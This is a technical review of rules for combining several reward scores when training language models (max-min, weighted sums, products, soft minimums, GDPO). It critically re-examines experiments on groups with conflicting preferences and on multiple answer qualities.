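The argument for taking the minimum of an ensemble assumes that there is one true reward and that each score is an estimate of it. If an answer instead scores 1 for one group of people and 3 for another, both scores may be right. The average welfare is then 2, and there is no error for the minimum to guard against. A developer may still use the lower score for fairness.

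With more data, reward models' estimates of the same quality should converge, bringing the minimum closer to the mean. But more data about two groups with opposite preferences only measures their disagreement more precisely, so the gap between the minimum and the mean remains.

The guarantee over unknown weights applies when the scores represent different people or qualities, because it concerns how important each score is, not how accurate. But it requires scores on a common scale, and it is useful only if the developer is unsure of the weights. A developer who has decided that every person counts equally, for example, already knows how much weight to give each group.

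Taking a single minimum across both groups and reward models can distort the result. Suppose two groups are equally well served, with a true average reward of 1.0 each, and each has an ensemble of five reward models. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, which supplied less feedback. The lowest of the five scores then averages 0.88 for the first group and 0.42 for the second, so a minimum over all ten scores would make the second group look much worse off, even though its scores are only noisier. A developer can avoid this by first estimating each group's reward from its own ensemble, correcting for noise, and then deciding how to weigh the groups.

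Max-min across qualities can even increase the risk of exploiting a reward model's errors, which ensembles are meant to reduce. If each quality has only one reward model, raising the lowest score means optimising hardest against whichever model gives it. This probably happened in the best-of-16 test by Son and colleagues, where the minimum did worse than the average because the harmlessness model was easy to exploit. A developer who wants both a floor on every quality and protection against reward-model errors would need several reward models for each quality.

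## Experiments with groups who disagree

If max-min protects badly served people in practice, the worst-off group should do better under it than under an equal-weight sum of the same scores. Testing this requires a separate score for each person or group, and only the rule that combines the scores can change. Two of the three main studies do this, and neither found a reliable benefit from the minimum. The third reports a clear benefit, but it compares max-min with a single reward fitted to pooled feedback, so it changes more than the combining rule.

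### Consensus statements for small groups

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) used Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, to write statements that small groups of people in the UK might all endorse. In groups of four or five, participants wrote short opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower the speed limit. The model used the question and the opinions to write candidate statements, which the same participants then rated for agreement and quality on seven-point scales. Altogether, 3,211 people took part in 746 groups.

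A reward model scored how much each member of a group would agree with a statement, given the question and that member's written opinion. The researchers combined the members' scores with a power mean. For each question, a version of Chinchilla fine-tuned on highly rated statements wrote 16 candidates, and the researchers showed participants the one with the highest combined score.

Participants preferred the statements picked by the mean to those from prompted but untuned versions of Chinchilla more than 70% of the time, and both the average rating and the lowest rating in the group rose. On questions that initially divided a group, everyone agreed at least somewhat with one of the statements in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% without the final selection step.

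In a further experiment, Bakker and colleagues picked statements by the mean, the product and the minimum, had participants rate all of them, and calculated the mean, product and minimum of each group's actual ratings. None of the rules picked the statements that scored highest on its own measure, as each would have if it worked as intended. Of the nine comparisons, one for each pair of rules on each measure, only one had a 95% confidence interval that excluded chance. In that comparison, statements picked by the mean had a higher minimum rating than statements picked by the minimum, the opposite of the intended result. If the rules made no difference and the comparisons were independent, at least one of nine intervals would exclude chance 37% of the time, so this reversal is weak evidence against max-min.

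The most likely reason for the null result is that the mean and the minimum usually favour the same statement. Bakker and colleagues suggest this, since picking by the mean already raised the lowest ratings. Suppose that a statement's score for each of five people is the sum of a shared part, such as how clear the statement is, and an independent personal part. If both parts are normally distributed with the same variance, the mean and the minimum have a correlation of 0.91 across statements. Picking the best of 16 statements by the mean then raises the minimum about nine tenths as much as picking by the minimum would. With no shared part, the correlation is 0.67.

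The candidates were probably also too similar for the rule to matter much. The language model had read all the opinions before writing, so each candidate was already an attempt at a compromise. Selection itself had only a modest effect. Participants preferred the 70-billion-parameter system to a 1.4-billion-parameter version 59.4% of the time, and Bakker and colleagues describe the benefit of selection as similar in size. If the best of 16 candidates beats a random one only about 59% of the time, the difference between two selection rules must be hard to detect.

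The experiment was probably too small to detect a difference between the rules. Of the 1,687 people in the evaluations, 1,396 took part in the other experiments, which leaves about 290 for the comparison of rules, or some 60 to 70 groups with four questions each. A 95% confidence interval for a win rate would extend about 6 percentage points either side, or further if ties were excluded.

Errors in the predicted scores are a third possible reason, and they affect the minimum more than the mean. The reward model learned from pairs of statements that the same participant had rated on the same question, so training didn't determine the zero point of its scores for each combination of question and opinion. An error in one person's zero point can change which statement has the highest minimum, as explained earlier, but not which has the highest mean. Bakker and colleagues assume "for simplicity"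 that the scores are comparable between people. If they aren't, max-min selection may have favoured the person with the lowest zero point instead of the least satisfied person.

When the researchers silently left some participants' opinions out of the prompt, those participants' agreement averaged 0.47 points lower than the others', but their quality ratings hardly differed.

### A lower bound for pooled rewards

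Chakraborty and colleagues begin with what a single pooled reward does to a minority. They define a group's alignment gap using the group's own average reward minus the KL penalty. The gap is the difference between the highest value that any policy could achieve on this measure and the value under the policy trained on the pooled reward. Their theorem gives a lower bound:

gap ≥ [λ / (64β²L)] · ε(1 − η) / D².

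Here η is the group's share of the feedback, and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The distance between two groups is how much their preference probabilities differ. If this group is the furthest from some other group, ε is how much further away it is than the next furthest group. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them. D limits the size of the features on which the rewards depend, and λ and L are constants that depend on the features and the policy. The bound rises as the group's share of the feedback falls and as its preferences become more distinctive.

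The theorem seems to be missing a square on the factor ε(1 − η). The proof squares an earlier bound on the difference between the pooled reward and the group's own reward. That bound contains both D and ε(1 − η), but the theorem squares only D. Squaring both leaves the direction of both effects unchanged but makes the bound much lower when groups disagree only slightly.

The gap is exactly β · KL(π ‖ πᵤ), where π is the trained policy and πᵤ is the best policy for the group alone. This follows from the derivation of the optimal policy at the start. In the earlier example, 80% of the feedback comes from a group that prefers y₁ to y₂ nine times in ten, and 20% comes from a group with the opposite preference. Let β be 1, let the reference policy give each answer half the time, and set the zero points so that both groups give the reference policy an average score of 0.

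| Training target | Probability of y₁ | Larger group's gap | Smaller group's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 0.74 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Separate rewards, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 1.32 |
| Separate rewards, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Separate rewards, max-min | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Max-min and a weighted sum that gives each group equal weight both more than halve the smaller group's gap. Weighting the separate rewards by group size is worse for the smaller group than pooling the feedback. Max-min still leaves both groups with a gap, because no single policy can be best for both. The theorem is therefore a reason not to pool the feedback of groups who disagree, but not a reason to prefer max-min to an equal-weight sum.

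Pooling isn't a reliable way to maximise total welfare either. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider how total welfare changes when one source of feedback gets slightly more weight. At the pooled solution, these changes average to zero across sources. Unless each change happens to be zero, a developer could raise total welfare by reweighting the feedback.

### Finding the groups and training on the worst-off

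Developers seldom know which annotators belong together. Chakraborty and colleagues find the groups with a form of expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between guessing who belongs where and refitting a model to each group:

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. Each annotator joins the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices together.
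3. The developer retrains each reward model on the comparisons made by its group, then returns to step 2 until the groups stop changing.

Policy training then alternates between finding the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and making a PPO update to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty. Always updating for the worst-off group can make the policy swing between extremes.

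Which group counts as worst off depends on the zero points of separately learned rewards. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) subtracts β · log E_π₀ exp(r/β) from each reward, separately for each prompt. Adding a constant to r raises the subtracted term by the same amount, so the unknown constant in each reward cancels. After the KL penalty, a group's own best policy then has a value of exactly 0, and every other policy has a negative value equal in size to the group's alignment gap. Max-min on the adjusted rewards therefore minimises the largest gap. The subtraction does not fix the rewards' units, so a group with more consistent annotators will still tend to have larger gaps.

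Chakraborty and colleagues first tested their method by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. They simulated a majority that supplied 80% of the feedback and preferred positive reviews, and a minority that supplied 20% and preferred short ones. A policy trained on the pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews. Max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. A short positive review satisfies both groups, so a weighted sum of the separate rewards might well have found the same solution.

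The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of user groups, P1, P2 and P3. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following a different preference prompt for each group. The training data had 30 users from each group, and the algorithm had assigned every user to the correct group by its fourth round. Real annotators would probably be harder to sort, because they don't all follow one of two fixed prompts.

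A single reward model predicted the choices of a minority group poorly. On P1, with equal numbers of users from each group, it predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. With ten times as many users from the first group, it predicted 71.6% of that group's choices and 42.0% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing.

The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's preferences on 50 prompts. The ratios give the share of users from groups A and B in the pooled data.

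| Training | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Pooled reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Pooled reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

Under the 10:1 pooled reward, every minority has a win rate below 50%, so training made the model worse for them. Max-min raises their win rates by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's. However, this comparison seems to change the data as well as the rule. Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the separate rewards from equal numbers of users, so the matching baseline is the pooled reward at 1:1. Max-min beats this baseline for all six groups, but for five of them the gain is 3 points or less, while each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points because the test used only 50 prompts. GPT-4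 acted as both annotator and judge, so the test cannot show whether real members of such groups would agree.

All the baselines in this study are single rewards fitted to pooled data. Neither the theorem nor the experiments compare max-min with a weighted sum of the separately learned rewards, although that experiment would have been easy to run once the algorithm had found the groups.

### Survey answers from many countries

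*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares rules for combining rewards on the same separate group scores. It uses a federated setting, in which each group keeps its data private and sends only reward scores to a central server. The groups are countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, which supplied 2,554 multiple-choice questions on topics such as politics, religion and technology. For each question, the data give the share of a country's respondents who chose each option.

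The policy was Google's Gemma-2B. In one task, it predicted how popular each option would be with "a typical group", and in the other, it ranked the options. The prompt named no country, so the model gave one answer for all of them. Each country scored the answer against its own predicted preferences, and the server combined the scores by taking their minimum, average or maximum, or by an adaptive rule. The combined score was the reward for PPO training.

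The adaptive rule gives more weight to countries with low past scores. If h is a country's past average score, its weight is proportional to exp((1 − h)/0.1), so a country whose average is 0.2 lower than another's gets 7.4 times the weight. These are the weights of the soft minimum with α = −10, applied to past averages. The full formula also takes exponentials of the weighted scores, but with many countries each weight is small, so the result is close to a weighted sum. Because the weights depend on averages over time, the adaptive rule resembles policy-level aggregation. The plain minimum works at the response level and may be determined by a different country's score on every question.

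When countries' scores are already similar, the adaptive rule switches to the plain average. This probably happened throughout some of the training runs, which would mean those runs did not test adaptive weighting. With a reward based on cosine similarity, for example, the adaptive rule and the average gave the same results to two decimal places on several measures.

Two of the six rewards that Srewa and colleagues tested, based on Wasserstein distance and KL divergence, measure how far the policy's prediction is from a country's preferences. Lower values are better, but the formulas contain no minus sign, so maximising them as written would make the policy's predictions worse, and the minimum would select the best-served country. Training on the Wasserstein reward cut the average distance from 0.10 to 0.05 under three of the four rules, so the sign must have been reversed somewhere. If it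 was reversed before the server combined the scores, the minimum selects the worst-served country, as intended. If it was reversed afterwards, the minimum selects the best-served country and the maximum selects the worst-served. These runs can't be used to judge max-min without knowing which happened.

The rewards for the ranking task don't have this problem, because higher values are better for all of them. One is a Borda score, which gives credit for each option that the policy puts in the right position. With four options, the positions are worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, from first to last. The table shows the results of using this score for both training and evaluation.

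| Rule | Average over countries | Worst-served country | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The minimum has the lowest result of the four rules in every column, including the one for the worst-served country. The average does best for that country, and the adaptive rule does best on the other two measures. Srewa and colleagues write that the adaptive rule also scores highest for the worst-served country, but the 0.61 they quote is the average over countries in their own table.

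The minimum may do badly here because it takes the lowest score on each question, while the table concerns the country that does worst overall. A country that scores low on most questions gets no extra weight on a question where another country scores lower. The minimum also stays the same when any score but the lowest improves, which gives training less information.

These differences are small, though, and the table has no error bars. When Srewa and colleagues trained on Kendall's rank correlation instead, the worst-served country's Borda score was 0.41 under the minimum and 0.40 under the average. When they trained on a score that rewards only a completely correct ranking, the Borda scores were 0.41 and 0.44 respectively.

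The fairness index measures only how much countries' scores differ, not how well the worst-served country does. It is the average over questions of 1 / (1 + (s/m)²), where s is the standard deviation of the countries' scores on a question and m is their mean. Two countries that both score 0.20 have an index of 1, while two that score 0.90 and 0.60 have an index of 0.96, although both are much better off. For rewards defined as distances, where smaller is better, the index can fall when every country gains. If two countries' distances shrink from 0.10 and 0.12 to 0.01 and 0.03, the index drops from 0.99 to 0.80.

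Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that their survey data may make it relatively easy to satisfy different groups at once. *APPA* (2026) has since tested the federated setting more broadly, on two datasets and three model families. It also sets weights from past rewards and uses a threshold on the fairness index. It reports that adaptive weights improved the worst group's performance by up to 28% compared with averaging, and in most cases gave better overall alignment than the minimum. Both results are what one would expect from a softer version of max-min, which lies between the average and the minimum and so should help the worst group more than the average does while reducing overall alignment less than the minimum does. Like the earlier study, *APPA* used multiple-choice questions, where groups' preferences are simpler than for long answers.

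### Max-min against a fair weighted sum

The studies support using separate rewards for each group more strongly than they support max-min. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a pooled reward can serve a minority very badly, but giving each group's reward equal weight might have fixed much of that. When Bakker and colleagues and Srewa and colleagues combined the same scores by the mean and by the minimum, the minimum did not reliably help the people it is meant to protect.

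These null results don't show that the rules are equivalent, because the tests included few cases where the rules would choose differently. The mean and the minimum choose differently when raising the worst-off group's reward lowers the other groups' total reward by a larger amount, as in the earlier example with answers scoring (1, 0) and (0, 2). Film reviews that can be both short and positive, or statements written to please everyone, rarely involve this trade-off. A more informative experiment would use groups that prefer opposite answers to unequal degrees, put their rewards on a justified common scale, and train on the equal-weight sum and the minimum from the same starting point.

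*MPO* comes closest to a direct comparison on long answers, although it balances three qualities (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour) instead of groups. It trained Qwen 2.5-7B for these qualities and measured win rates against the original model. With β = 0.5, the worst-group method of Chakraborty and colleagues had a lowest win rate of 46.1% across the three qualities, against 50.0% for an equal mixture of three models, each trained on one quality. The MPO method, which also aims at max-min but mixes those three models with worst-case weights, reached 53.1%. The worst-group method used different reward models from the other two, which may explain part of its lower score. Even so, one max-min method scored below the equal mixture and the other above it, which suggests that how a developer implements max-min can matter as much as whether they use it.

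## Experiments and training recipes for several qualities of one answer

Williams tested seven rules for combining a dozen scores for different qualities of an answer and found no reliable difference between the rules. Later experiments did find differences, mostly in favour of products and soft minimums over plain sums. But several of these experiments changed both the rule and the scale of the scores, or judged the results by a measure close to the one the winning rule maximises.

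### Seven functions on the same scores

GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the comparisons for Williams's preference models, one for each principle. He combined the models' scores with these functions:

- a weighted sum, with weights fitted to human preferences by logistic regression
- the minimum
- a soft minimum
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance
- a low quantile, set at one third
- the median
- the geometric mean

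He first tested how well the combined scores from six of the seven functions, all but the variance penalty, predicted human choices in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. All six did better than a single preference model, and about equally well. He then trained GPT-2-medium, the smallest of his five language models, with each function and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the results, but the differences were "indistinguishable from noise".

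The human evaluation used the larger model, Llama-2-7B, and compared only one combination rule, the weighted sum, with a single preference model. Raters preferred the weighted sum by a large margin over 4,238 ratings. The study is therefore good evidence for splitting a preference into principles, but it offers little evidence about which rule works best on a larger model.

The functions differed in whether they rewarded or penalised sycophancy. Annotators had tended to prefer the more sycophantic answers, so the regression gave a negative weight to the sycophancy score, which was higher for less sycophantic answers. The minimum, the median and the geometric mean have no weights, so they rewarded answers for being less sycophantic.

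Williams's soft minimum can also rank a better answer below a worse one. It averages the scores with weights proportional to exp(−r/T), where r is the score and T sets how soft the minimum is. Raising a score that is already high reduces its weight, which can lower the average. With T = 0.1, the scores (0.5, 0.7) combine to 0.524 and (0.5, 0.9) to 0.507. This violates Williams's requirement that raising one score should always move the result in the same direction. The log-mean-exp formula described earlier gives 0.557 and 0.568, which is the right order.

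Williams found fairly strong correlations between some of the principles. When scores rise and fall together, the rules for combining them rarely rank answers differently. Helpfulness and harmlessness are a harder test of these rules because they often conflict.

### Adding the logarithms of probabilities

Wang and colleagues trained language models on helpfulness and harmlessness with a form of the product rule. They start from a target policy that makes good answers more likely by multiplying each answer's reference probability by P(good | x, y)^(1/β), where P(good | x, y) is the probability that people would judge the answer good. The optimal policy for a training reward u multiplies the same reference probability by exp(u/β), so the two policies match if u = log P(good | x, y).

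They count an answer as good if it beats a reference answer on every quality. As explained earlier, the probability of this is a product if the judgements are independent. With gᵢ as the answer's gain in score over the reference answer on quality i, the reward is

u = log[σ(g₁) · … · σ(gₙ)] = log σ(g₁) + … + log σ(gₙ).

The slope of log σ(g) is 1 − σ(g), the probability of losing to the reference answer, so each quality matters less as the answer improves on it. In the earlier example, a rise from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of winning adds 2.3 to the raw score but only 0.009 to the transformed one. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability and β = 1, training on the raw score makes the better answer ten times as likely as the other, while training on the transformed score makes it only about 1% more likely.

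When a score is far below the reference, log σ(g) is close to g and its slope is close to 1. The rule therefore compares two answers that fall far below the reference on every quality almost as an equal-weight sum of raw scores would. Because the slope never exceeds 1, no quality's influence on training can grow without limit, as it can under a product of raw gains when one gain is close to zero.

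Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference from a plain sum with two answers. One beats its references 90% of the time on both qualities, while the other wins 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. Each answer's raw gains add up to 4.39, so the sum scores them equally. The products of their win rates are 0.81 and 0.45, so with β = 1 the balanced answer becomes 1.8 times as likely as the other.

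In the experiments, PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, was trained with two reward models of 220 million parameters each. The baseline was the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. A larger reward model scored the answers, and an answer counted as a win if it beat the original model's median answer on both qualities. The sum of transformed scores won more often than the baseline, both in PPO training and in best-of-k selection with up to 191 samples. Its lead was largest when training moved the policy far from the reference, where the policy trained on the weighted sum began to exploit errors in the reward models.

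The measure of success favours the transformed sum. In best-of-k selection, the reference score for each quality was the original model's median, so the transformed sum maximised an estimate of the same probability that the judge measured, while the weighted sum maximised a different quantity. A fairer test would also report average helpfulness and harmlessness and include the minimum of the two probabilities.

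The transformation also improved training on helpfulness or harmlessness alone, so part of its benefit does not come from combining scores. It reduced the use of lists and of advice to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models overrated. But best-of-k selection and PPO runs that stay close to the reference model leave little room to exploit these errors, so the improvement there probably comes from the combination rule.

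A test on helpfulness alone showed that both steps of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference score made no difference without the log-sigmoid. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference score of zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw score, as one would expect if the zero point of a learned score varies between prompts.

### A transformation borrowed from economics

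Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, bend the reward at a fixed threshold τ. Their inspiration is a set of assumptions in economics called the Inada conditions, under which a first piece of bread is worth far more than a hundredth. A score r becomes

- b · (r − τ) at or below the threshold
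- [(r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1] / (1 − γ) above it, or log(r − τ + 1) if γ = 1.

The factor b penalises low scores and γ sets how quickly further gains lose value. The best setting in the search was b = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0, applied only to the harmlessness score. The result was added to the raw helpfulness score.

The table shows how much a small rise in the raw score adds to the reward. The distances are from the reference score for the log-sigmoid, from the threshold for the utility-inspired curve, and from the baseline for the product of gains.

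| Reward | 2 below | At the point | 2 above | 4 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Utility-inspired, b = 2 and γ = 1 | 2 | 2 just below, 1 just above | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Logarithm of the gain (product rule) | undefined | no limit | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If developers applied the utility-inspired curve with γ = 1 to every score, the combined reward would follow the product rule when the scores are above their thresholds, with each baseline one point below its threshold, and would be a weighted sum when they are below. When developers transform only the harmlessness score, the combined reward is a sum in which harmlessness has diminishing returns.

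Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and had a language model compare its answers with those of a model trained on the untransformed sum. On harmlessness, 55% of the comparisons were ties. The new model won about 34% and lost 11%, a win rate of 75% excluding ties. On helpfulness, its win rate excluding ties was 52%.

Another result in the paper casts doubt on this gain. With b = 1 and γ = 0, the transformation only subtracts τ from the score, which cannot change the best policy. An appendix tests this setting on helpfulness with τ = −3, which adds 3 to every helpfulness score. The resulting model also won 75% of the decided comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. With τ = −5, the figures were 47% and 57%. The gain may therefore come from variation between training runs, or from the training algorithm's sensitivity to an added constant, rather than from the curve.

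Using one threshold for every prompt may also have weakened the method, given that Wang and colleagues got poor results with a fixed reference of zero.

### A geometric mean of user and model welfare

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies two scores that are already weighted sums. User welfare, U, gives half its weight to answer quality and the rest to short answers and quick reasoning. LLM welfare, L, represents the developer's goals, not the model's well-being. It gives 40% of its weight to answer quality, 20% to length and 40% to whether the model reasons in a prescribed game-theoretic format. The reward for an answer is the geometric mean, √(UL).

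They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four kinds of task and compared the geometric mean, √(UL), with an equal-weight sum of U and L as the reward. The geometric mean produced higher "social welfare" on all four, but social welfare is also √(UL), the quantity this reward trains the model to maximise. The table therefore shows answer quality and the total U + L, which the equal-weight sum should maximise.

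| Task | Quality, trained on the sum | Quality, trained on the geometric mean | U + L, trained on the sum | U + L, trained on the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.419 | 0.498 | 0.918 | 1.028 |
| Writing | 0.725 | 0.762 | 1.177 | 1.218 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.910 | 0.923 | 1.416 | 1.472 |
| Harmful and harmless requests | 0.609 | 0.980 | 1.424 | 1.446 |

Training on the geometric mean gave a higher total on every task than training on the total itself. This could not happen if both runs had found their best policies at a similar distance from the reference model. Either the geometric mean is easier to optimise, perhaps because it directs training towards the weaker score, or the runs differ for reasons unrelated to how the scores were combined.

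The large difference in quality between the two models on harmful and harmless requests also looks unreliable. Quality makes up half of user welfare, yet the models had almost identical user welfare on this task (0.620 and 0.622). In a separate analysis of behaviour on the same dataset, they responded appropriately 94.3% and 97.3% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also asked people to rate answers, and the model trained on the geometric mean averaged 4.15 out of 5. But they compared it only with the original model and one trained on example answers, not with the model trained on the sum.

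### Normalising each reward before adding

A different problem appears with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

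Developers who use several rewards usually add them and then normalise the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, that this can hide differences between answers. Their method normalises each reward within the group, adds the results with any chosen weights, and then normalises again over the whole training batch.

Suppose a model writes four answers, and automatic checks score each one 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. The table leaves out the final normalisation over the batch, which does not change the order.

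| Answer | Correct | Right format | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

The first three answers have the same total score, so adding the scores before normalising gives them the same advantage. GDPO gives the correct answer a larger advantage because correctness is rarer in this group and has a smaller standard deviation.

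GDPO is therefore still a weighted sum, but it divides each weight by the reward's standard deviation in the group. In a group of 16 answers, a check that only one answer passes, or only one fails, has about twice the weight of a check that half of them pass, so GDPO does not consistently favour the harder goal. This kind of normalisation assumes that a typical difference matters equally on every score.

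GDPO doesn't recover all the information lost by adding the rewards before normalising them. For example, if three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, GDPO with equal weights gives them all zero advantage, although Liu and colleagues claim the advantages are non-zero. When two rewards add up to the same total for every answer, one falls by exactly as much as the other rises, so their normalised values cancel. GDPO can separate answers with equal totals only if the group also contains an answer with a different total, the weights are unequal, or there are more than two rewards.

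GDPO was tested on tool calling, where a model chooses a software function and fills in its arguments. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard benchmark.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Correct format, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 3B model | Correct format, 3B model |
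|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO on the sum | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives larger advantages when totals differ more. The 1.5B model then reached 29.3% accuracy but never used the correct format, probably because the format reward has a much smaller range. When a group's answers differ only in format, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges that difference; without it, the format signal stays weak.

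On mathematics and coding, models trained with GDPO usually broke length limits less often than those trained with GRPO, but they were not always more accurate. For example, on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 84.3% after GDPO and 85.2% after GRPO.

### Rewards that count only after another goal is met

Changing the weights did not reliably change what the models learned. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. Staying within the limit was much easier than answering correctly. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly affected how often answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

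They then used a gate, which gives the point for length only if the answer is also correct. If both rewards are 0 or 1, the total becomes

correct + correct × short.

A wrong answer scores 0, a correct long answer 1 and a correct short answer 2. This scoring combines a sum with a product. An all-or-nothing product would give a correct long answer 0, the same as a wrong one. If the scores were simply added, a short wrong answer would score the same as a correct long one.

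The table shows the results on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 hard problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with the gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with the gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy with both algorithms, but more answers exceeded the limit. On four other mathematics benchmarks, adding the gate to GDPO changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. The AIME differences are uncertain too, because that benchmark has only 30 problems.

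### Products and soft minimums for designing molecules

Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, compare sums with the other rules under both GRPO and GDPO. They train language models to modify drug candidates. Each task names several properties, such as toxicity or the ability to enter the brain. The model must make a set minimum improvement to each property that is below its target, while keeping the others within a tolerance.

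The GRPO reward is the geometric mean of the property scores, each between 0 and 1. A property that needs improvement scores 0.5 at its target, and the steepness of the curve depends on the required margin. A property that should stay the same scores close to 1 within its tolerance, and its score falls quickly outside it.

Suppose all four properties in a task need improvement, and the curve's steepness is 5 divided by the margin. A molecule that just reaches every target scores 0.5 on each property. Another scores 0.95 on three properties and about 0.007 on the fourth, which it doesn't improve at all. The second molecule has the higher arithmetic mean (0.71 against 0.50), but the first, which meets every target, has the higher geometric mean (0.50 against 0.28).

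Under GDPO, the normalised scores can be negative, so the geometric mean no longer works. Gao and colleagues use a soft minimum instead:

A = −log[exp(−A₁) + … + exp(−Aₙ)],

where Aᵢ is the molecule's normalised score for property i. Apart from a constant, this is the soft minimum described earlier with α = −1.

Normalisation changes the meaning of a molecule's lowest score, because Aᵢ compares the molecule with the other three in its group instead of with the target. If all four molecules are equally toxic, each has a normalised toxicity score of 0, even if all of them are far too toxic. The soft minimum may then give most weight to a less urgent property on which the molecules differ.

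The next table gives results for a model based on Mistral 7B, tested on 500 molecules for each of five tasks. A success means every property in the task met its requirement. Similarity to the original molecule is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Success rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
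| GRPO, geometric mean of 0–1 scores | 48.9% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, arithmetic mean | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO, soft minimum | 37.3% | 0.57 |
| GDPO, soft minimum with 0–1 scores | 47.0% | 0.59 |

The model trained on the arithmetic mean did worse than the model with no reinforcement learning. The differences are far larger than the sampling error of about 1 percentage point, which does not include variation between training runs. The task also suits the geometric mean and soft minimum, because a molecule that fails one requirement counts as a failure however good its other properties are.

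The table has no result for the arithmetic mean of the 0–1 scores, so the effect of the rule is harder to isolate under GRPO. One property, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, has a required margin of 1.0, while the others have margins of 0.1 or 0.2. It could dominate an unscaled sum, but changing its units would not affect how a geometric mean ranks molecules. Different units cannot be the whole explanation, however, because GDPO already puts every property in units of its own standard deviation, and the arithmetic mean did even worse there.

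Neither alternative was clearly better than the other. With the 0–1 scores, the geometric mean had a higher success rate on Mistral (48.9% against 47.0%), while the soft minimum did better on Llama (43.4% against 40.3%). Software predicted the properties during both training and testing, so some of the successes could be molecules that exploit errors in the predictions.

### Recipes that use several rules at once

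*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, uses GDPO to train models that describe images. A judge model splits each description into separate claims. One reward is the share of these claims that are true and about something a person could point to in the image. Another is the share of a reference description's details that the model's description covers. A third is the average of ratings for clarity, fluency and coherence.

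The final advantage is a weighted sum of the three normalised rewards, but the scores within those rewards are combined in other ways. Each claim has to pass both checks, which is equivalent to multiplying binary scores, while the three language ratings are averaged. A gate also sets the language reward to zero if the description is much shorter or longer than the reference. Both limits are needed because longer descriptions cover more details and shorter ones contain fewer mistakes.

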